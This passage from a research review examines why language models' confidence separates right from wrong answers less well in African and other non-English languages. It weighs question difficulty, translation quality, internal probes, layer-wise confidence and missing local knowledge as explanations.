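Grimbly added question difficulty to the comparison between languages. The study covers English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Wolof, and relies mainly on two translated benchmarks. AfriMMLU has 500 four-option exam questions per language in five subjects. AfriXNLI has 600 items per language, and for each one the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model answered every question several times with the options in different positions, so that a preference for a position such as option A would average out.

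The main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, plus Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. Unless stated otherwise, confidence is measured by token probability over the option letters.

Grimbly scored the difficulty of each English question as the share of 5,226 other models that got it wrong, using public records of their answers. A second score uses the errors of the models in the study, excluding the one being evaluated. AfriXNLI has only this second score, because the public records don't cover it.

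On all the AfriMMLU questions, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy was 69% in English and 35% in the African languages. On AfriXNLI, the AUROC was 0.78 in English and 0.58 in the African languages.

Grimbly first checked whether a smaller share of right answers lowers the AUROC by itself, by discarding right English answers at random until English accuracy fell to the level for African languages. The gap hardly changed, going from −0.219 to −0.223 across ten models (the seven plus three more sizes of Qwen2.5).

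This is what the definition of AUROC predicts, because discarding right answers at random doesn't change how confident the remaining ones tend to be. The hypothetical English test used earlier to illustrate the measures had 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones at 0.9 confidence, and 10 of each at 0.5. Discarding half of the right answers at each level leaves 36 and 5. Accuracy falls from 82% to 69%, but the AUROC is

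(36 × 10 + ½ × (36 × 8 + 5 × 10)) / (41 × 18) = 0.72

just as before. The reweighting that Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose cannot change the AUROC either, because it gives all right answers one weight and all wrong answers another. It is useful for comparing ECE between languages, but a gap in ranking needs a different control.

### Keeping the hard questions

In practice, errors are concentrated on hard questions rather than spread at random, so Grimbly next lowered English accuracy by changing how much each question counted. One method starts with the hardest English question and adds easier ones until English accuracy reaches the level in the African languages. Grimbly calls the resulting set the hard tail. Another method keeps every English question but gives the harder ones more weight until accuracy matches. The table gives AUROC on AfriMMLU for the African languages minus AUROC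 for English, so a negative value means that confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better in English.

| English questions used | Difficulty from 5,226 other models | Difficulty from the other models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| Hardest half | −0.084 | −0.059 |
| Hard tail (accuracy matched) | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| Hard tail, same questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.062 |
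| All, weighted towards hard ones (accuracy matched) | −0.001 | −0.048 |
| Hardest tenth | +0.060 | +0.202 |
| All, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.157 |

When accuracy in English matches accuracy in African languages, the gap is close to zero. This is because English confidence ranks the questions that remain after matching about as badly as confidence in African languages does, not because confidence in African languages has improved. On the hardest tenth of questions by the first difficulty score, English confidence has an AUROC of only 0.54.

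The hypothetical test shows why this happens. Its AUROC of 0.72 comes entirely from the difference in confidence between the easier questions, which the model answers at 0.9, and the harder ones, which it answers at 0.5. Within either group, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. A researcher who kept only the 20 harder questions would conclude that the model's confidence was useless, although the model had not changed.

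The hard-tail comparison is therefore unfair to English in one respect, because it drops the easy English questions but keeps the full mixture of easy and hard questions on the African side. When Grimbly restricted both languages to the same hard questions, a small gap in favour of English came back. On AfriXNLI, matching accuracy even reversed the gap, with African AUROC 0.097 higher than English on the hard tail.

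The calibration gap also reverses. On all AfriMMLU questions, the ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. But it was 0.09 lower in the African languages than on the English hard tail, because models answer many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly. Someone who saw only the second comparison would conclude that the models are better calibrated in Hausa or Wolof than in English.

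A question can be hard because it is misleading or because the model barely understands it, and these probably affect confidence differently. The hardest English questions seem to include many misleading ones. On the hardest tenth by the second difficulty score, the ten models got 16% right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Their AUROC there was 0.37, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Seven of the ten are Qwen models and share many errors, which exaggerates the effect. On the hardest tenth by the first score, accuracy was 31%. Faulty answer keys explain little of this, because removing the questions that an earlier audit flagged as erroneous changed the hard-tail difference by only 0.005.

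A model may get a Wolof question wrong because it can't read Wolof, and an English question wrong because it is a trick question. These errors have different causes, so matching accuracy does not make the two cases comparable.

### Comparing at equal English difficulty

For the last row of the table, Grimbly sorted the English questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, computed an English and an African AUROC within each group, and averaged over the groups. This keeps the easy questions in the comparison but removes, equally in both languages, whatever a model gains from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

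Between 54% and 91% of the original 0.216 gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and how the groups were weighted. African AUROC was lower for each of the seven models. In the ten-model version with the second difficulty score, Grimbly had to remove 175 of the 479 questions, starting with the most influential, to bring the gap to zero, so the result does not depend on a few odd questions.

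Grimbly rejects the conclusion that difficulty explains a minority of the gap and weaker confidence the rest, because questions that are equally difficult in English do not produce equal accuracy across languages. In the four easiest groups, accuracy in the African languages was between 46 and 56 percentage points below accuracy in English. The two came within a point of each other only in the hardest group. A question that is easy in English can be very hard for the same model in Luganda, but the comparison counts it as easy in both.

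Across models and difficulty groups, the gap in AUROC between languages rose and fell with the gap in accuracy (correlation 0.86), and the fitted line puts the AUROC gap near zero where the accuracies are equal. This fits the difficulty explanation, but the two accuracies were close only where both were near chance, and there confidence did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones in either language. The data therefore don't show how large the AUROC gap would be if a model answered, say, 70% of a group correctly in both languages.

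A question's difficulty in English is also a poor guide to its difficulty in African languages. Across questions, accuracy in English and accuracy in African languages correlated at 0.35 on AfriMMLU and 0.15 on AfriXNLI. Some of the mismatch may come from translation. Translators produced the Ewe, Lingala and Wolof versions of AfriMMLU through French, and every system tested on the Lingala version of AfriXNLI performs at chance, which suggests faulty items.

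Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested directly whether translated questions keep their difficulty. Item response theory comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, it gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The researchers fitted this formula separately in each language to the answers of about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They then used the questions with the most stable difficulty to put English and the other language on a common scale. This corrects for one language being harder overall and leaves only the changes in difficulty specific to individual questions.

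Difficulty shifted significantly across languages for 48% of the questions on a mathematics benchmark and 32% on a general exam benchmark. In Swahili, 69% of the exam questions shifted. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, difficulty rankings correlated at 0.67 between English and Spanish but only 0.29 between French and Swahili. Grouping Swahili questions by their English difficulty therefore puts many of them in the wrong group.

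### One curve for accuracy and ranking

Grimbly also plotted AUROC against accuracy for 287 model-language pairs, using results from AfriMMLU and a reading test. English and African results lie close to a single curve. On average, AUROC rises by about 0.06 for every ten percentage points of accuracy, though the curve flattens at high accuracy. Results for six non-African languages that Grimbly left out of the fit also lie close to the curve.

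The curve is the best evidence for the difficulty explanation, since accuracy alone predicts the AUROC fairly well. But its points come from different models answering different questions, and the equal-difficulty comparison still finds a gap in the same data. Reading a language poorly could also lower both a model's accuracy and its AUROC, which would produce the same curve.

In both Qwen families, the gap was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion, although one might expect larger models to narrow it.

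| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, African | AUROC, English | AUROC, African | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 34% | 0.818 | 0.575 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 39% | 0.895 | 0.631 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 33% | 0.766 | 0.579 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 40% | 0.878 | 0.631 | 0.247 |

Confidence improved in the African languages too, but the gap widened because the larger models gained 11 to 13 percentage points of accuracy in English and only 5 to 7 in the African languages, so English moved further up the curve. Progress in English is therefore a poor guide to how useful confidence will be in Ewe or Oromo. Grimbly ran the 32-billion-parameter models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected them slightly.

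### Does translation keep difficulty constant?

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to difficulty. It compares each language with English on translations of the same items, "to control for item difficulty", and treats any remaining difference as an effect of language. The 25 models it tests are newer and much more accurate than Grimbly's. They are open decision models, which are language models that developers have tuned to return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which tool to use or whether a message is harmful. Other software then acts on those probabilities. The comparison uses 1,880 English items and 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages.

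Accuracy fell in every language, by 3.5 percentage points on average, with the smallest drop in Malay (1.6) and the largest in Swahili (7.3) and Tamil (7.8). Confidence fell by only 1.8 points on average, so the models became more overconfident outside English. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil. AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.867 on average, and from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil.

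These gaps are much smaller than Grimbly's 0.216, and the fall in accuracy could account for most of them. Based on the slope of Grimbly's curve, a 3.5-point drop in accuracy should lower AUROC by 0.021, and Du and colleagues found a drop of 0.022. For Tamil, the expected drop is 0.046, and the measured drop was 0.042. The match is rougher than it looks, because the models and tasks differ and the curve is flatter at high accuracy. Still, it gives little reason to think that confidence in Tamil is much worse than expected from the accuracy in that language.

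Even in English, models are more overconfident on hard question sets than on easy ones. If confidence falls only half as much as accuracy from English to Tamil, harder questions could therefore be the cause. The result would show a separate effect of language only if confidence lagged further behind accuracy than it does between easier and harder English questions with the same difference in accuracy.

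The study's own results also undermine the assumption that translated items are equally difficult. The researchers gave the models the same items, from a reading test and a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in both the benchmark's human translation and a new translation by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and clearly higher in 12. On the second test, average accuracy was 81.2% with human translations, 87.1% with the model's translations and 91.2% in English. The researchers suggest that a language model's translations stay closer to the English wording. Similarly, *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers school assessment questions in 43 languages, reports that two models were no less accurate on machine translations than on human ones.

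Overconfidence changed along with accuracy. On the second test, it averaged 3.6 percentage points across the ten languages with human translations and 1.4 with the model's translations. In Vietnamese, it fell from 8.2 to 2.4. The language and the underlying questions stayed the same, so the language itself cannot explain the extra overconfidence with human translations. A human translation may be harder to read, or it may contain an error that makes the official answer wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a model could answer the translated question correctly and confidently and still be marked wrong.

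Difficulty also depends on which model is answering. On the same Tamil items, eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy on average, while thirteen built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Overconfidence grew by 5.3 points in the Qwen group and 1.5 in the Gemma group. The two base models differed before any tuning for decision tasks. No single difficulty score for Tamil questions could be right for both groups, which is a problem for any comparison that takes its difficulty scores from other models.

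### What would separate the explanations

In Huang and colleagues' tuning experiments, confidence in low-resource languages rose significantly while accuracy improved little or not at all. The questions had not become harder, so difficulty cannot fully explain miscalibration. However, this result concerns the level of confidence and does not show whether confidence became worse at ranking answers.

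Another option is to change the language in which a model reasons. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about questions left in their original language, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages closed. The researchers conclude that models largely understand low-resource languages but are weak at generating text in them. This result would count against the difficulty explanation if accuracy had not changed. If English reasoning also produced more right answers, both explanations predict the improvement. Grimbly notes that the study holds accuracy fixed only within a language. When Grimbly translated the African-language questions into English, about a quarter of the equal-difficulty gap closed, but accuracy also rose.

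A more decisive test would measure each question's difficulty separately in each language, by how often other models get that version wrong. A researcher could then choose English and Swahili sets with the same spread of difficulty, on which the model under study has the same accuracy. If the model got 70% right on both and the AUROCs were equal, difficulty would account for the raw gap. If the AUROC were 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Swahili, the model's confidence would distinguish right from wrong answers less well in Swahili for some reason beyond difficulty. The difficulty scores would have to come from models with similar strengths in Swahili, given how differently Qwen and Gemma handle the same Tamil questions.

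Grimbly's models were too weak in the African languages on AfriMMLU for this comparison. The closest alternative is the reading test, where 14 pairs of a model and an African language reached at least 50% accuracy. AUROC there was 0.11 higher in the African languages than in English, but the English figure again came only from the hardest English questions.

The models that Du and colleagues tested are strong enough, with around 90% accuracy in English and about 7 points less in Swahili. But an AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and models this accurate give few wrong answers. At 90% accuracy, a benchmark of 500 questions yields only 50 errors, or five for each of ten difficulty groups. The test would need harder questions or several thousand per language, and speakers of each language would have to check the translations.

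## The case that models hold a sound signal and fail to express it

A language model could contain a good estimate of whether its answer is right and still report a poor one. Several research groups argue that this happens in many languages and explains part of the gap with English. If they are right, developers could improve confidence estimates in Swahili before models are as accurate in Swahili as in English, either by reading the estimate from inside the model or by changing how the model puts its confidence into words.

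A model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. Information about whether an answer is correct could be lost in the last few layers, before the model produces any probabilities, or between those probabilities and the confidence the model states. Either loss would help explain the language gap only if it were larger in other languages than in English.

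### A probe trained in French

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's hidden states. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained one to predict whether a model's French answers were right, then applied it unchanged to answers in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions that called for short free answers. Up to 5,237 questions per language came from MKQA, a translated benchmark from which the researchers removed questions with time-sensitive answers. Another 4,215 came from Global-MMLU, without the answer options. GPT-4.1 models judged whether each answer was right.

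The probe first takes a weighted average of the hidden states h_ℓ over all layers, and then turns it into a confidence:

h = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + b)))

Training fits the layer weights α_ℓ (which sum to 1), a vector v and an offset b, and does not change the language model. The vector v is a direction in the space of hidden states, and confidence rises as the hidden state moves along it. If the same direction separates right from wrong answers in Spanish, the probe will work without Spanish labels.

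The table gives AUROCs for Qwen on MKQA. Both probes use the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and token probability is an average over the answer's tokens.

| Language | Accuracy | Probe trained in French | Probe trained in the same language | Token probability | Verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
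| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The French probe ranked answers about as well in Spanish and Russian as in French, so at least some of the information about correctness takes the same form in different languages. It did worst in Japanese. A probe trained in Japanese reached 0.87 there and one trained in English reached 0.78, so the information was present, but the French probe didn't detect it. The Japanese labels were also less reliable, because the judge marked some right answers as wrong.

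However, the hidden states added little to the output probabilities. Averaged over the six languages, a probe trained in the same language had an AUROC only about 0.01 higher than token probability on MKQA and 0.04 higher on Global-MMLU. The AUROC of verbalised confidence was 0.10 lower than that of token probability on MKQA, but the drop was as large in English as in the other languages, and there was almost no drop on Global-MMLU. These results give no sign of a loss specific to languages other than English, but all six languages have plenty of text, and a low-resource language might behave differently.

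Calibration transferred less reliably than ranking. In the five new languages, the French probe's ECE for Qwen on MKQA was between 0.16 and 0.24, while a baseline that used only the accuracy on the training data averaged 0.04. With Llama, the ECE was 0.11 in Russian but 0.54 in Spanish, the closest relative of French among the five. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration transfers badly when the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. That can't explain the Spanish result, because Llama's accuracy was similar in French (27%) and Spanish (24%).

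### Doubt or difficulty

A probe can predict correctness without detecting the model's own doubt. Training pushes it to use anything in the hidden states that correlates with correctness. If a model usually gets dates wrong, a probe can do well by recognising questions that ask for a date. The hidden state would then contain only the type of question, and the probe would learn from the researchers' labels that the model usually gets that type wrong.

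Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For Qwen, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.67 across the five new languages on each question set, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for the probes that used the finished answer. Since chance is 0.5, the prompt-only probes had about three-quarters of the other probes' advantage over chance in ranking answers.

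Question difficulty could also explain why the probe tends to work better in related languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard found that translated questions kept their difficulty ranking much better between English and Spanish than between French and Swahili. A probe that had learned only which questions are hard in French would therefore do well in Spanish and badly in a distant language.

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting how hard the question is, but it may also be detecting whether the model has an answer in its hidden state before it writes anything, which is information about the model's knowledge. To hold difficulty constant, researchers could sample many answers to one question and check whether the probe gives the right ones higher confidence than the wrong ones. They could also check whether a probe built on Qwen's hidden states predicts Llama's errors as accurately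 as Qwen's, which would suggest that it detects difficulty both models share.

Someone who only wants to know which answers to check can use predicted difficulty just as well. But the distinction matters for the claim that models fail to express an estimate they already hold, because there may be no such estimate until someone trains a probe on labelled answers. Removing the middle layers from the probe's input did make the probe worse. But the language model itself was unchanged, so this result shows where the information is, not whether the model uses it.

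### Confidence before the last layer

Zhou and colleagues, whose comparison of eight models found worse calibration outside English, also looked for information that the last layers lose. Their method doesn't train a probe. The model first answers a multiple-choice question as usual, say with B. The researchers then take the hidden state h_ℓ from each earlier layer and apply the conversion that normally follows the last one:

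p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

W is the model's own output matrix, which turns a hidden state into a raw score for every token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The confidence at layer ℓ is the probability of B under p_ℓ. The answer stays B at every layer, so only the confidence changes and accuracy stays the same.

In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages it was best in the late-intermediate layers, from about layer 24 of 32, and then got worse. Reading confidence at layer 29 instead of the last layer lowered the ECE by more than 13 percentage points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but made calibration slightly worse in English.

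Zhou and colleagues propose that the intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and that the last layers convert it into words. They argue that alignment training, which is mostly in English, adapts this conversion to English and makes confidence in other languages less reliable. The explanation agrees with earlier research on shared representations, but they didn't retrain any model to test it.

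Some of the improvement may have a simpler cause. Suppose all answers have the same confidence at any given layer, so that the ECE is the difference between that confidence and the accuracy. If confidence rises gradually from near 0 in the early layers to 0.84 at the last, and the model is right 18% of the time, then some layer will have a confidence close to 0.18 and an ECE close to zero.

On mathematics problems, LLaMA3's best-calibrated layer was later in languages where the model was more accurate. Confidence here is the gap in probability between the most probable token and the runner-up, averaged over the answer. In Bengali, where the model got 18% right, the expected calibration error was 66% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. The best layer was 27 in French and Thai (41% right), 28 in Japanese (45%), and 29 or 30 in Russian, German, Spanish and English (53% to 64%). The best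 layer may therefore just be the one where confidence, as it rises through the layers, passes the model's accuracy.

This explanation fits less well on the MMMLU exam questions, where LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident at the last layer in languages other than English. A change in AUROC is also harder to explain this way, because it requires a different ranking of the answers.

### Combining layers with LACE

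Zhou and colleagues use the earlier layers in a method called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language, it measures the ECE of every layer on labelled questions, keeps the layers that have a lower ECE than the final layer, and averages their probabilities. A recalibration step fitted to that language can follow. The table gives averages over the MMMLU languages, including English, on questions not used to choose the layers.

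| Source of confidence | LLaMA3: ECE | LLaMA3: Brier score | LLaMA3: AUROC | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.230 | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 20.2% | 0.226 | 0.63 | 9.2% | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 14.3% | 0.228 | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| One set of layers for all languages | 11.8% | 0.202 | 0.74 | 13.1% | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.205 | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
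| LACE, temperature scaling | 4.3% | 0.197 | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| LACE, isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.205 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

Isotonic regression recalibrates confidence by fitting a rising step function rather than a smooth curve. All answers on the same step get the same confidence, and these new ties can lower the AUROC, as they probably did for LLaMA3.

The fall in LLaMA3's ECE from 22.4% to 3.1% overstates what the earlier layers contribute. LACE gets a separate correction for each language, whereas the researchers fitted a single correction for the last layer on all the languages together. Fitting the last layer's correction separately for each language might have removed much of the error. The Brier score improved far less than the ECE, and isotonic regression halved LACE's ECE without improving its Brier score.

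The rise in LLaMA3's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 is better evidence of lost information, because no strictly increasing correction of the last layer's confidence could raise AUROC within a language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the rise was larger, from 0.65 to 0.79. But Aya gained nothing on MMMLU, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.70 on the reading test Belebele, so the loss seems to depend on the model. Part of LLaMA3's gain may also arise because the answer-letter probabilities apparently were not rescaled in some languages. Rescaling them might recover some of the ranking from the last layer alone.

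LACE helped less when models wrote free answers. On MKQA, it lowered LLaMA3's average ECE outside English from 25.7% to 21.1% but raised its English ECE from 15.5% to 18.2%. On mathematics problems, it halved ECE outside English, from 38.4% to 19.3%, but again worsened calibration in English.

The method also needs labelled questions in every language. The main experiments used 1,000 per language, which Zhou and colleagues consider attainable for many languages. The layers chosen with 500 questions overlapped closely with those chosen with 1,000 (0.88, where 1 means identical sets), but with 100 questions the overlap was only 0.51. AfriMMLU has only 500 questions per language, so choosing layers with 500 would use up the whole test.

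### Reasoning in English

The signal may also get lost when a model has to write in a language it handles badly. Alfarano and colleagues concluded this from their 22-language study, in which reasoning in English closed the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages. They inferred that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages.

The finding is a good reason to try English reasoning, but it doesn't show that understanding is intact. The gap can close even if a model misunderstands many questions, as long as it is less confident on those. English reasoning may make misunderstandings easier to detect without making them less common.

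Studies of accuracy suggest that models often misunderstand questions. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tested models with and without help understanding the question. With this help, one Qwen3 model's average accuracy on mathematics problems in ten languages rose from 66% to 83%, and its accuracy in its weakest language rose from 7% to 68%. Failures of understanding were the main source of the gap between languages in every model tested, and had an especially large effect in Swahili and Telugu.

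Other results point to both problems. According to *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), comprehension failures made up about 34% of errors in Latvian whichever language the model reasoned in. But in Telugu, conceptual mistakes made up 28% of errors when the model reasoned in Telugu and 14% when it reasoned in English. Grimbly found that the raw AUROC gap between English and African languages was about half as large on elementary mathematics questions, where most answer options are numbers and there is less to read.

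The computation that precedes the written reasoning also seems to be weaker in Swahili than in English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes experiments that cut the written reasoning short and tested whether models could still answer. On the easier of two sets of mathematics problems, models could often still answer in English and Chinese, but much less often in Swahili. The gap was smaller for a larger model but did not disappear. If the only problem were in the writing, cutting it short should not hurt performance more in Swahili than in English.

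A model can misunderstand a question and also fail to express its doubt about it. In an example from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), a model reasoning through a Swahili word problem about kittens writes that it is unsure what the wording means and considers other readings. It then computes 3 × 12 instead of the correct 3 × 7, and its final answer doesn't mention any doubt, so someone who reads only the answer would have no reason to check it.

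Reasoning may also create an estimate that did not exist before. *Read Your Own Mind*, by Podolak and Verma, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions. Podolak and Verma conclude that a model has to explore the possible answers before its stated confidence can be trusted. If they are right, reasoning in English could help because the model explores answers better in English, even if it held no sound estimate beforehand.

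### From probabilities to words

Verbalised confidence is the only signal most users see. In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 exaggerated its certainty in every language they tested and performed markedly worse in lower-resource ones.

Grimbly's study suggests that putting confidence into words adds calibration error in African languages. On AfriMMLU, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in those languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal. The extra error appeared in six of the seven models.

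Grimbly obtained the two signals with separate prompts, which produced the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions. But the extra error remained on the questions where the answers agreed, so differing answers can't fully explain it. All the prompts were in English. On AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the extra error was small.

The ranking results are less clear. In English, AUROC was 0.82 for token probability and 0.71 for verbalised confidence. In the African languages, it was 0.60 and 0.54. The absolute drop was therefore larger in English. As a share of the token-probability AUROC's margin over chance, the drop was larger in the African languages (0.06 of 0.10, against 0.11 of 0.32), but that margin was already small.

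Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern for LLaMA3 in languages with more text. On MKQA, verbalised confidence had an ECE 13 points higher than token probability in English, but only 7 points higher on average in the other languages. On mathematics problems, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than token probability, in English and elsewhere. Model size may matter too. In Alfarano and colleagues' comparison, measures based on probabilities worked best for smaller models and verbalised confidence for larger ones. Grimbly's largest models had 32 billion parameters, so the results for African languages may not hold for much larger models.

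Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open model variants on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They compared four confidence signals. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by self-consistency, hedges such as "probably", and then stated percentages. English was the best calibrated language overall, although its lead over French was not statistically significant. Language remained associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy. This is some evidence against the difficulty explanation, but two languages with equal accuracy can still differ in which questions are hard.

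Token probability lost its advantage in a smaller test without answer options, where it had an ECE of 0.537, compared with 0.490 for hedges. Terranova and colleagues' explanation is that the token probabilities in a free answer reflect how fluent the text is more than whether it is right. Asking for a hedge also worsened the calibration of the probabilities that the hedge was meant to express. The ECE of the answer letter's probability was 0.11 when the model gave only the letter and 0.28 when it also gave a hedge.

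A hedge also has to mean the same thing to the reader as it does in the model's output. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying certainty in several languages, and asked ten native speakers of each language to estimate the lowest and highest chance of being right that each answer conveyed. After removing unreliable annotators, they had seven to ten readings of each of 80 answers per language. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi readers gave relatively high values to the least certain answers, and Japanese readers gave relatively low values to the most certain ones.

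Readers in different languages saw different phrases, so some of these differences may come from what GPT-5 mini wrote rather than how people read it. Readers of the same language also disagreed. For a quarter of the Japanese answers, the readers' ranges fell into two groups that did not overlap. One of these answers means roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be A". Some readers seemed to take such a double hedge to mean almost no confidence, and others a low to moderate amount, so no single percentage would be right for all of them.

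## The case that missing local knowledge matters more than language

Most studies so far have translated questions without changing their content, for example by asking American exam questions in Yoruba. People who speak Yoruba also ask about their own towns, laws and customs, and a model may have been trained on very little text about these in any language. Some researchers think this lack of text is a bigger problem than the language of the question. They think calibration carries over fairly well from English to other languages when the subject is widely documented. It fails when the training text barely covers the subject, because the model makes more mistakes without becoming much less confident.

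Something similar happens when the language stays the same. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes a finding that errors increase as facts become less popular, while confidence does not fall in proportion. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found this pattern in product recommendations. When Mistral made recommendations for Amazon shoppers, 52% of the products it suggested to shoppers seeking popular items were in the catalogue, compared with 28% for those seeking unpopular ones, but its average confidence hardly changed.

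A plausible reason is that a question about an obscure subject can be worded just like a question about a famous one. "Who founded the Teleki Blanka Prize?" has the same form as thousands of questions a model can answer, so the wording gives little reason for doubt.

### Questions from Marathi news

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested this view in Marathi, an Indian language, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the paper's full title, "temporal" refers to assessing confidence before and after the model answers, not to the date of the facts.

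The model first receives only the question, with instructions to estimate its chance of answering correctly without solving the problem yet. It then answers, reasoning step by step. Finally, it receives the question and its own answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Both estimates are verbalised confidence. In the Marathi tests, the instructions are in Marathi too.

Kale used 750 English trivia questions from TriviaQA, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Google Translate produced the Marathi versions, and two native speakers checked samples. For the local test, three native speakers wrote 201 new questions from Marathi news reports that predate the models' cutoffs. One question was which city the politician Bachchu Kadu was visiting in 2023.

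Translation changed the ECE by between −0.016 and +0.051, depending on the model, the subject and whether the estimate came before or after the answer. Asking local questions instead of trivia had a much larger effect.

| Model and time of estimate | ECE, English trivia | ECE, translated trivia | ECE, local questions | AUROC, English trivia | AUROC, local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.521 |
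| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 | 0.606 | 0.579 |
| Claude, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.656 | 0.558 |
| Claude, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.703 | 0.616 |

On the local questions, the estimate made after answering had an ECE 0.12 to 0.13 lower than the estimate made before. On English trivia, the two were about equally good. Attempting an answer therefore seems to give the model useful evidence about local questions, although the remaining error is large.

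The evidence about ranking is weaker. The confidence GPT-5.4 gave before answering was already close to useless for ranking its English trivia answers, so it could not get much worse. With 201 questions, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.55 also extends at least 0.08 in each direction, and Claude's AUROC fell by only slightly more than that, about 0.09.

Translation also worsened Claude's calibration. Its ECE on trivia rose by 0.051, which is small beside 0.421 but still an increase of about 70%. The 95% interval for the English figure is ±0.023. If the Marathi interval is about as wide, the two do not overlap.

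### What else differed between the two Marathi tests

Kale warns that the translated and local questions differ in several ways, so the gap cannot be put down to locality alone.

Differences in grading probably do not explain the gap. A matching procedure scored the translated answers against English and Marathi reference answers, while native speakers graded the local answers by hand from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Automatic matching tends to reject some correct answers, and partial credit raises scores, so both should make an overconfident model look worse on the translated questions than on the local ones. The smaller number of local questions does not explain the gap either, because small samples inflate ECE only slightly, not by 0.2.

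The local questions may be harder than TriviaQA's partly for reasons other than being local. TriviaQA has been public since 2017, so the models may have seen many of its questions and answers during training. The local questions are new, and the published examples concern particular news events from 2022 and 2023, so they may also be hard because the events are recent. Some may have more than one correct answer. A national politician visits many cities in a year, so the question about Bachchu Kadu may have several, of which the source article gives one.

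Kale does not report accuracy on the local questions, so it is difficult to rule out that they are simply harder. Lower accuracy alone would raise an overconfident model's ECE.

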